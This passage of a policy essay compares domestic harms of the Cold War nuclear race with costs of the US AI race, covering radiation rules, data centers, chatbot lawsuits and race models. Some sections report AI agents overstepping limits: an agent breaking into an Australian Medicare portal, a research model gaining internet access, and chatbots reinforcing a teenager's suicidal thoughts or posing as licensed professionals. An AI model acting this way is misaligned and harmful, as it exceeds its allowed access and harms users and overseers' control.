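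*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the better team doesn't always win. It finds that rivals are usually safer when each can see how good the other is than when each knows only its own ability, because a wide gap in ability reduces the pressure to cut corners. The opposite holds when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The first finding fits one part of the atomic bomb's history. The paper quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

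*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines a race between a leader and a laggard. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. One that is close behind and very hostile takes the risk while still behind, so the danger can fall when it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can be partly self-defeating, because states then feel freer to use it.

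In all of these models, the disaster hurts the racers themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that it "affects all states equally", and their historical example is Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That would have killed Groves and Oppenheimer along with everyone else. But the Trinity test exposed the Ratliffs and their grandson to fallout while the people who ordered it were at a safe distance.

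More recent models make similar assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both players the same loss from ruin, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) a disaster's only effect on the two firms is to end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger as shared, as its title indicates. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is a partial exception. In its game, a company can advance 1.5 steps a round by being unsafe or 1 step by being safe, and the accumulated risk falls only on the winner. But that risk still falls on a racer, because the game has no bystanders.

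The assumption that a disaster would also harm the racing teams makes sense for an accidental nuclear war, and it explains why people who fear a disaster might still risk one. But it matters a great deal for the American cases, as a small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows. A single team with no rival gains nothing by cutting safety and would suffer the disaster itself, so it chooses complete safety. If the disaster instead falls entirely on outsiders, the team gets no benefit from safety, so even the slightest expense makes it choose none, although it still has no rival.

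In the condition given earlier, the published models hold w near 1 and vary q and V. In the mines and the dairies, q was close to zero and w was very low. Less hostility between Washington and Moscow might have led to fewer bombs and less mining, but it would not have ventilated the mines that stayed open.

### Harms without a race

If low w was the main cause, similar harms should turn up where there was no race, and they do. From 1932 to 1972 the Public Health Service left about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated to record the course of the disease. It told them they had "bad blood" and withheld treatment even after penicillin became standard in the 1940s. No foreign rival was involved. In those decades the same service also examined uranium miners without telling them about radon. Holaday testified that keeping such findings from workers was "routine procedure"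 in every industrial survey he knew of, going back many decades.

Leaded gasoline resembles fallout more closely, because it exposed almost everyone to a small dose. Workers making the additive in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in 1924. After a brief pause, federal health officials let sales resume, and lead stayed in some American road fuel until 1996. The additive's makers wanted profits, and for years they could insist that critics prove the harm first. Lederer's *The Cold War and Beyond* traces military and other government-sponsored experiments on Americans to before 1940, when there was no nuclear race either.

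These examples show that this kind of harm can happen without a race, but the nuclear race still contributed. It created the demand for uranium and plutonium. It also gave the AEC unusual powers of secrecy, and officials can more easily ignore people who don't know they are in danger and so don't complain. A race can therefore lower w as well as raise q, which is the main weakness of treating them as separate causes.

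The beryllium plants suggest how much publicity mattered. The AEC bought beryllium for the same race, yet it enforced limits at the plants after newspapers reported deaths. The miners died much later, so publicity was not the only difference, but public attention could apparently make the agency careful even when the race had not eased.

### The standards of the time

Another explanation is that people in the 1940s and 1950s thought differently about risk and consent. Holaday's remark about industrial surveys supports this, and so does the common practice of experimenting on patients without asking them. This difference in attitudes probably explains why so few doctors objected.

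The standards of the time do less to excuse the people in charge. ACHRE concluded that those who carried out secret releases understood that they had a duty to limit risk, and the planners of the Green Run could compare it with Hanford's existing emissions guidelines. Holaday admitted knowing that his silence was wrong. The standards excuse a doctor who gave a harmless tracer in 1948 much more readily than they excuse an agency that ignored its own engineers.

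### The deterrence defense

The broadest defense accepts all of this and says that the price was still worth paying. Nuclear weapons, on this view, kept the Soviet Union from attacking and prevented a third world war. The arithmetic looks favorable. Suppose that fallout and mining eventually kill 15,000 Americans, roughly in line with the dose-based estimates, and that a world war would have killed 50 million people. Then the weapons were worth those deaths if they lowered the chance of such a war by more than:

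15,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Many people would accept that nuclear weapons kept the peace, but others doubt it. The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace without them. The weapons also created a danger of accidental war, most famously during the Cuban missile crisis. No experiment can settle the question, but the required reduction in risk, 3 in 10,000, is small.

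This calculation compares the weapons program with no program at all, but the miners needed the same program with fans in the mines. The deterrent value of the bombs is a reason against fans only to the extent that fans would have reduced it. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear warheads, so a slightly slower or more expensive supply of uranium would hardly have changed Soviet calculations.

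A defender can reply that when the stakes are this high, even a tiny effect counts. Cutting radon by four-fifths would have prevented about 268 of the 335 extra lung cancer deaths in the miners' study. With 50 million lives at stake, the fans would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of war by more than:

268 ÷ 50,000,000 = about 5 in a million

The point about the arithmetic is fair, but nobody in 1951 could have estimated a ventilation fan's effect on the chance of a world war to within five in a million. Nobody could even have known whether the fan would raise or lower that chance, since healthier miners might have stayed longer and dug more ore. Officials who count imagined effects that small can excuse almost any harm, because they can always think of some way a precaution might help the enemy.

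Even where the race did require putting people at risk, the state could have compensated those it injured. Paying a sick miner in 1960 would have taken money and an admission of fault, and neither would have slowed bomb production.

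## Who bears the costs of the AI race at home

American officials now cite the race to build advanced AI as a reason for loosening radiation rules and overriding state laws. In other disputes, such as the one over a data center's gas turbines in Memphis, mostly critics make the connection to the race.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, proposed to drop the rule that licensees keep radiation exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires licensees to stay below the legal dose limits where that is reasonable. In the proposed rule, the NRC cited global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" as one reason for the change, saying that this competition and a national energy emergency "demand urgent action". The NRC gave much more space to its argument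 that ALARA had become too subjective and that licensees kept cutting tiny doses without a sensible stopping point.

The rule is still a proposal. The NRC published it on July 15 and took comments until August 31 (Greenberg Traurig, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). Senator Patty Murray of Washington, Hanford's home state, asked for more time, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that 45 days was enough (Nieh 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to finish rewriting its rules by November 23, 2026, and in February the NRC still planned to issue this one that day. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, lists February 17, 2027. The major reactor rule that the NRC finalized in October is a separate one, on the use of government test data in license applications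 (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

The NRC would replace ALARA with a series of dose levels, all below the dose limits, that trigger progressively stricter precautions. Trump had also told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC kept the model and decided against fixed limits because it found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold. An earlier draft would have dropped the model, according to sources in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). The NRC also did not adopt the higher dose limits that Idaho National Laboratory had recommended a year before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

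Nieh's main defense of the proposal is that the limits stay the same. "What we're eliminating is unnecessary ambiguity," he said in the NRC's press release. The standard limits would remain 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. But an employer could let a worker exceed some annual limits as long as the total over several years stayed within bounds, and a licensee could apply for a higher public limit in a particular case.

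The press release also describes the limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's proposed rule, which cites a 2020 analysis concluding that a safe threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what a worker may legally receive in a year.

### What the change would cost and save

Few workers come near the limit now. Those at American nuclear plants who receive a measurable dose average roughly 1 mSv a year. Suppose that without ALARA the average crept up to 5 mSv, and that a worker stayed for 30 years. On the National Research Council's figure of 0.1 cancers per sievert:

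(0.005 − 0.001) × 30 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 12 extra cancers per 1,000 workers

This is an invented example. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep radiation doses down.

The best argument for the proposal is that some licensees spend far more to avoid a given radiation dose than the NRC's published value for avoiding it. That money might do more good elsewhere, and needless expense could hold back nuclear power, which doesn't pollute the air. Yet in 2021 the agency rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that the principle required only reasonable efforts. It still accepts that description, but its view of how inspectors and licensees apply the principle has changed. It could have tried correcting them first. The NRC considered issuing a clarification and concluded that it would not have a lasting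 effect.

The estimated savings are small. The NRC expects the industry to save $9.53 million a year, and itself and state regulators to save about $1 million more. American nuclear plants generate around 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even if they received all of the industry's savings:

$9,530,000 ÷ 780,000,000,000 = about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour

That would make no noticeable difference to an AI company's power supply. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh told reporters that clearer rules could help companies building new, smaller reactors move faster. That could increase the effect on the AI race, but the NRC has not shown that it would.

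### The Energy Department's memo

The Energy Department sets the radiation rules for its own sites, including Hanford and the weapons laboratories. On January 9, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed a memo to remove from those rules the principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to E&E News' *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, the memo gave the change "high" urgency for companies in the department's reactor pilot programs, which aimed to have three new reactors running by July 4. *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, by the lawyers Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), quotes the memo's reasons as reducing "economic and operational burdens" and following the scientific evidence. E&E News connected the pilot programs to power for AI data centers, which it called a national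 security priority for the administration.

The department then denied the story. On January 16 a spokesperson wrote, "As of now, ALARA standards have not been removed or modified," according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*. NukeWatch's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* described the memo as still needing Wright's final signature. But Camacho (2026), in *DOE kills radiation safety standard*, cites a person familiar with the policy who confirmed that Wright had made the decision and that the department would work out replacement standards later. By July, McDermott reported that the department had stopped using ALARA. The denial was probably accurate about the written rules in mid-January but misleading about what Wright had decided.

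The department had also rewritten a set of nuclear safety directives and shared them with the companies it was regulating. According to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), the new directives cut requirements for security and environmental protection, and the department did not publish them until a month after reporters revealed that they existed.

### The orders of May 2025

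Trump signed the orders behind these changes on May 23, 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) discuss three of them in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The first, on the nuclear industry, refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and calls for ten large new reactors to be under construction by 2030. The second directs the Energy Department to designate AI data centers on its sites as critical defense facilities. The third gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also contains the claim, quoted by AIP, that the radiation models "lack sound scientific basis".

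Guerra and Khlaaf infer that the supposed AI race was the underlying motive for weakening the radiation rules, because the orders were issued together. They argue that most scientific bodies support the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and that Trump offered no tested alternative. They add that he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consult the Energy and Defense departments, which want AI to advance quickly. According to them, an earlier order had already made the commission less independent by putting its rules under White House review. They also note that nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years to develop, while AI companies want the power by 2028.

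The NRC has since accepted their point about alternatives and kept the linear model for lack of a better one. On safety, it replies that only excessive caution will go. The point about timing is a strong argument against haste, because a rule that mainly affects reactors opening in the late 2030s can hardly help anyone win a race in the 2020s. Their account of the motive is less convincing, because the AI race has probably given a new argument to an old campaign. Opponents of ALARA petitioned the NRC in 2015 to abolish it, and AIP notes that Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, proposed the same.

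### Data centers on weapons land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and the power plants to run them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department gave the AI race as its reason, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the contest for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". Oak Ridge and Paducah enriched uranium for weapons, and Savannah River made plutonium.

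These sites have advantages because the government owns and guards the land and already has power lines there. Much of the land was never contaminated, so the risk to construction workers and neighbors depends on which parcels developers use and how carefully anyone checks the soil first. Guerra and Khlaaf write that one of the May 2025 orders encourages exempting reactors on federal sites from environmental review. Such exemptions would make soil checks harder for outsiders to follow.

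### Gas turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center called Colossus in South Memphis in 2024, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The local grid could not supply enough power right away, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The company at first ran the turbines without an air permit. The county health department accepted that temporary equipment could operate for up to 364 days without one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, argued that the law has no such exemption for turbines of this size. In the spring of 2025, the center photographed 35 turbines from the air, and heat images suggested that 33 were running. It estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen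 oxides a year.

In June 2025, the NAACP announced that it intended to sue xAI over the unpermitted turbines. On July 2, the county gave xAI a permit to run 15 turbines until January 2027. The permit requires pollution controls, and opponents appealed it. xAI also set up turbines for a second data center in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue over those too, and state regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines there the next month.

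The air measurements are poor. The city had a laboratory test the air at three places on two days in June 2025 and announced that it had found no dangerous levels of pollution, but it did not test for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 79 percent right around the site and 9 percent in Boxtown since the data center opened. A change in peak levels is weak evidence about average exposure, and neither result establishes that anyone became ill.

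Local officials defended the project by citing jobs and tax revenue. Critics inferred the connection to a race between countries. The evidence for commercial competition is clearer, since xAI boasted of building the data center in 122 days, and waiting for permits and grid power would have taken longer. Cleaner equipment would have required some additional time and money, so this precaution, unlike the fans in the uranium mines, may have involved a real trade-off with speed.

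### Electricity bills

The costs of the power supply reach many more people. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor estimated that demand from data centers, including ones not yet built, added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year beginning in June 2025. Spread evenly, that is:

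$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million = about $139 a person

Businesses pay part of this, so household bills rose by less than the figure suggests.

Data centers do not always raise other customers' electricity bills, because a big new customer can help cover a grid's large fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024. But prices can rise when demand grows faster than the supply of power plants, as it has in PJM's region. Ohio regulators responded in 2025 by requiring new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Officials often cite the AI race to justify building data centers, but the claim that ordinary customers are paying for it comes mostly from consumer advocates and the market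 monitor.

### What the public learns about testing and accidents

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top AI models for up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It is unclear whether the secrecy protects an advantage over China or spares officials from criticism.

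The government has shown it is willing to stop a product. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government is therefore acting as a kind of regulator, under rules the public cannot read.

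Companies have reported some accidents within months. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) dates most of them to May or June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. That delay was much shorter than the 37 years for which the Green Run stayed secret, but it was still long for people whose records may have been exposed. Nobody outside the companies can know how many cases they have not published.

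A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and would probably exclude a data breach that hurt nobody. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymized annual summaries.

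The same law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, if their job involves assessing or managing them. Other employees have less protection. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would cover AI workers more broadly. Karl Herde and Duncan Holaday had no comparable protection when they learned what was happening to farmers and miners.

### Liability and state laws

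Congress has not given AI companies anything like the indemnity that covered the contractors at Rocky Flats. People who believe a chatbot has harmed them can sue its maker, and some have. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish enough about how their systems work, while Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed treating AI systems as products, which would make it easier to sue over defects.

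The fight over state AI laws is much more clearly connected to the race. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies. That is a fair complaint about conflicting rules, but it is a better reason to replace state laws with one adequate federal law than to remove them first.

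AI companies have made their own proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

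### Inspectors inside the companies

Some AI companies have let outsiders examine their work from inside, which the AEC seldom did. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

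AI companies that admit outside evaluators differ considerably from an agency whose own employees inspected its work. A few outsiders with good access could have reported the radon levels in the uranium mines within a year. But the companies choose whether to invite evaluators, and one that dislikes their findings could decline to renew the agreement. No law requires a competitor to accept them at all.

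OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new controls, including a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The eleven-day pause implies that whoever ordered it did not believe that any delay might lose the race. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had its own interest in containing a model that might damage the company.

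### Opinion polls

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. It includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

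Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead of China, and people answering these questions did not have to choose between the two. The questions also do not measure how much more people would pay in bills, or how much pollution they would accept, to keep that lead.

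## How far the comparison with AI holds

In the nuclear cases, one agency both promoted the weapons and regulated their safety, officials kept secrets to avoid lawsuits, and the harm came late and was hard to trace. The people exposed usually had little power, and the government covered its contractors' liabilities. AI companies work under some of these conditions but not all.

### Builders who set their own safety rules

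Private companies build the leading AI models, so no agency holds the position the AEC did. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that industry does far more to define safety in AI than it did in nuclear arms control, where governments built and guarded the weapons. The conflict of interest is now mostly inside the companies, because the same firm trains a model, chooses the tests and decides whether the results justify release. Its safety staff are in much the same position as the safety staff at Hanford, who pressed for cleaner operation but worked for the people who needed the plutonium.

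The government has a milder version of the AEC's problem. The Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI and also houses the federal center that tests models. The Energy Department leases land to AI data centers on old weapons sites where it also writes the radiation rules.

An AI company is still easier to check than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was, because its critics can buy access to its products and it has competitors. A safety engineer who quit the AEC in 1950 had few other places to do the same work.

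### Secrecy and lawsuits

The AEC could classify a paper because it might lead to a lawsuit. AI companies can't classify documents, but they can settle lawsuits out of court. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She said a chatbot had drawn him into a sexualized relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 the company and its part-owner, Google, agreed to settle her case and four others on confidential terms (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings.

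Companies can also keep a dispute private through arbitration, in which a private judge decides the case. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that, in another family's case, a Texas court put a child's claims on hold until an arbitrator decided that the company's arbitration clause did not cover them.

The Garcia settlement came less than two years after the boy's death, whereas nuclear victims waited at least 33 years for an offer of money. Confidentiality may also suit a grieving family, but the next family has to start again without the evidence. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) points out that the settlements also left the main questions about liability undecided.

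The larger difference is that AI companies have no immunity like the one that defeated the Navajo miners. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the Garcia case proceed and rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that a chatbot's output is protected speech. States have sued too. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, including a psychiatrist with a fake license number. In the fallout cases, by contrast, the government was the defendant.

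### Harm that is hard to count

Character.AI reports more than 20 million monthly users. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them would die by suicide each year anyway, which is close to the world average:

20,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a group of chatbot users would have about 2,000 suicides a year without the chatbots. Chance alone would shift that number by about 45. If the chatbots raised the risk by 2 percent, they would cause 40 more deaths a year, and nobody could see the increase in the total. They might also prevent some suicides, which would hide the harm further. Harm from fallout is difficult to detect in the same way.

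It is often easier to judge whether a chatbot harmed a particular person than whether fallout caused a particular thyroid cancer, though, because there is a transcript. Nobody can tell from a tumor whether iodine-131 caused it, but a jury can read what a chatbot wrote to a child the night he died. The transcript does not prove that he would otherwise have lived, but it is much better evidence than the Utah plaintiffs had.

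Slower effects of AI, such as changes in how children learn or make friends, could be as hard to trace as cancer. About three in ten American teenagers already use chatbots daily, according to a Pew survey that Levine cites. Joseph Lyon's team was able to compare southern Utah with the north, but in a few years there may be too few teenagers who have never used AI to form a comparison group.

### Who is exposed

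Unlike the residents of St. George, who did not choose to be exposed to fallout, chatbot users choose to open the app. That difference matters less when the user is 14, and Character.AI did not bar minors from open-ended chats until November 2025. It also matters less when people don't know what they are agreeing to. The uranium miners chose their jobs without being told about radon. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Kentucky's attorney general alleges the company used children's personal disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Some people affected by AI had no choice, including those living near the gas turbines in Memphis.

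Children have little power of their own, but these children have had strong allies. Arizona did almost nothing for the Navajo miners, whereas 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for selling Character.AI's assets after it went bankrupt. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge indicated he would overrule the objections, though the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

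### A company that could not pay

Taxpayers covered the Rocky Flats contractors' settlement. Character.AI had no such backing when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Running costs were probably the bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites a report that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. An injured person can therefore go uncompensated because a company failed for reasons other than the injury claims against it.

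The first effect of a company's bankruptcy is usually to stop lawsuits against it. In May 2026 a judge paused a suit by voice actors against Lovo, an AI voice company that had just filed for bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its liabilities at only $17,788. That estimate evidently left out anything Lovo would owe if it lost the suit.

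The company can then ask to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as Character.AI does in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer gets the app without the old liabilities, and people with claims share the sale money with other creditors, after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one bidder will pay over $32 million in cash and other value for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. The first bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two deals would bring in at most about $45 million in cash. Character.AI owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch.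 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The court had not approved either sale by December 5 and had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. It is unclear what the families who are still suing will get. Some have also sued Google, which can pay, but a startup's victims will not usually have a defendant with that much money.

Character.AI had been active for only four years. A company that young may close before slow harms appear. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a firm less when it is nearly broke, because it cannot lose more than it has. The Rocky Flats contractors had less reason to take care because they were indemnified, but the plant's neighbors were eventually compensated.

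Compensation would be useless after the worst kind of AI failure, one that killed most people or left them permanently under machine control. Accidental nuclear war is a better comparison for that danger than fallout, because the builders would suffer too.

### Whether losing to China would be worse

The main argument for racing is that Americans would suffer more if China won. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that authoritarian states with the lead could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. It adds that such states are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which makes catastrophic accidents more likely.

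The nuclear record supports part of this, since the Soviet Union treated the people near its plutonium plant worse than the United States treated those near its own. But both governments hid their failures to about the same extent.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, and say that AI need not speed up overall. Their figures suggest room for some precautions. As of May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. In their financial model, a three-month delay costs a typical large American data center about $178 million, or 1.8 percent of its roughly $10 billion value. A company would try hard to avoid that loss, which helps explain the rush in Memphis. But the model covers ten countries and leaves out China, so it cannot show how much a delay would help China.

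*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on AI that could match people at most valuable tasks. In one, James Fearon argues that such AI would not make a reliable first strike or a perfect defense possible, so even a country with a huge lead could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the United States would lose money and influence by losing the race, but it would not be defenseless against China. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which beating China would not prevent.

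Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could be safer if it is open, because the most dangerous time is the long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage replies that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. The nuclear record supports Brundage on harm at home, since Hanford's releases and Mayak's dumping were worst when work at each plant was most rushed. But Kreps is mainly concerned with war between states, and the nuclear race was never open enough to test her idea.

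### Rivals who were not racing

Some states in past technology races misjudged their opponents. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives two examples. Physicists pushed for the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash program by June 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, an intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. The army and navy had doubted the Soviet lead, but officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years.

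Belfield and Ruhl accept that the physicists were right to hurry in 1942, given what they knew. They advise gathering better intelligence and judging it calmly. This is sensible, but all their examples involve overestimating a rival. By contrast, many Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, years before they expected it.

It is also harder to check whether an AI rival is racing. Analysts could look for missiles in satellite photographs, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the RAND collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. AI progress is fairly easy to fake. Belfield and Ruhl pointed to America's lead in chips, research and talent, but analysts cannot tell from that lead what the country behind is trying to do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe China as mobilizing to close the gap.

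Relative to the economy, the AI effort is already larger than the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. According to the Carnegie paper's estimate, the biggest American technology companies will spend about 2 percent of GDP on AI computing in 2026. If the fear of China is exaggerated, the waste could be very large, although the companies would spend much of this money anyway in the hope of profit.

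A correct estimate of Soviet strength would have done little for the people the weapons program injured. For example, ventilation fans in the uranium mines were worth their cost regardless of how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

### How much risk is acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that talk of a race lowers the standard of safety. It describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed ways to decide how much risk from a technology the public should accept. Starr thought engineers should measure the risk and elected governments should set the limit. In AI, Khlaaf and West write, companies and AI safety organizations now do both, and use the supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk, especially in military systems.

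Their view of the Cold War is too kind. They say that open democratic debate largely set the limits, even for nuclear technology. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people. The government's study of uranium miners found about 335 extra lung cancer deaths among 4,100 men over roughly 35 years:

335 ÷ 4,100 ÷ 35 = 0.0023, or 23 a year per 10,000 men

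The miners' risk was 23 times Starr's limit. The comparison is rough, because societies often accept higher risks for workers than for the public, and Starr's work came after most of the miners' exposure. Still, no democratic body had chosen that level of risk, and the miners did not know about it.

Khlaaf and West's warning about race talk has held up better, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later gave competition in AI as one of its reasons for proposing to drop ALARA. They also dismiss much of AI's ability as hype. That view has aged badly, because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was capable as well as unreliable.

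### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Khlaaf and West reject the parallel between AI and nuclear weapons even though they borrow nuclear safety standards. They point out that AI is not itself a weapon. McNamara describes critics who think the comparison comforts and misleads policymakers, because AI needs new rules of its own. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control worked for nuclear weapons partly because inspectors could see the facilities.

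These are good objections to copying arms treaties. They are weaker objections to comparing how governments and companies treat people at home, because an official can hide a hazard from the public whether or not foreign inspectors could find it. Leaded gasoline may be a closer match for consumer AI than the bomb, since private companies sold it and millions of people used it.

McNamara mentions one difference that does favor speed. AI could improve medicine and clean energy, so a delay could lead to deaths among the citizens a precaution is meant to protect. The bomb program had some peaceful uses, such as medical isotopes, but its warheads did not help treat sick children in Utah. A regulator who slows AI therefore has to count the lost benefits, which is easier for a particular precaution, such as a month of testing, than for AI as a whole.

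### Breaking up the AEC

By the early 1970s Congress had accepted that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In January 1975 it abolished the AEC, giving civilian safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the AEC's other work, including weapons, to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

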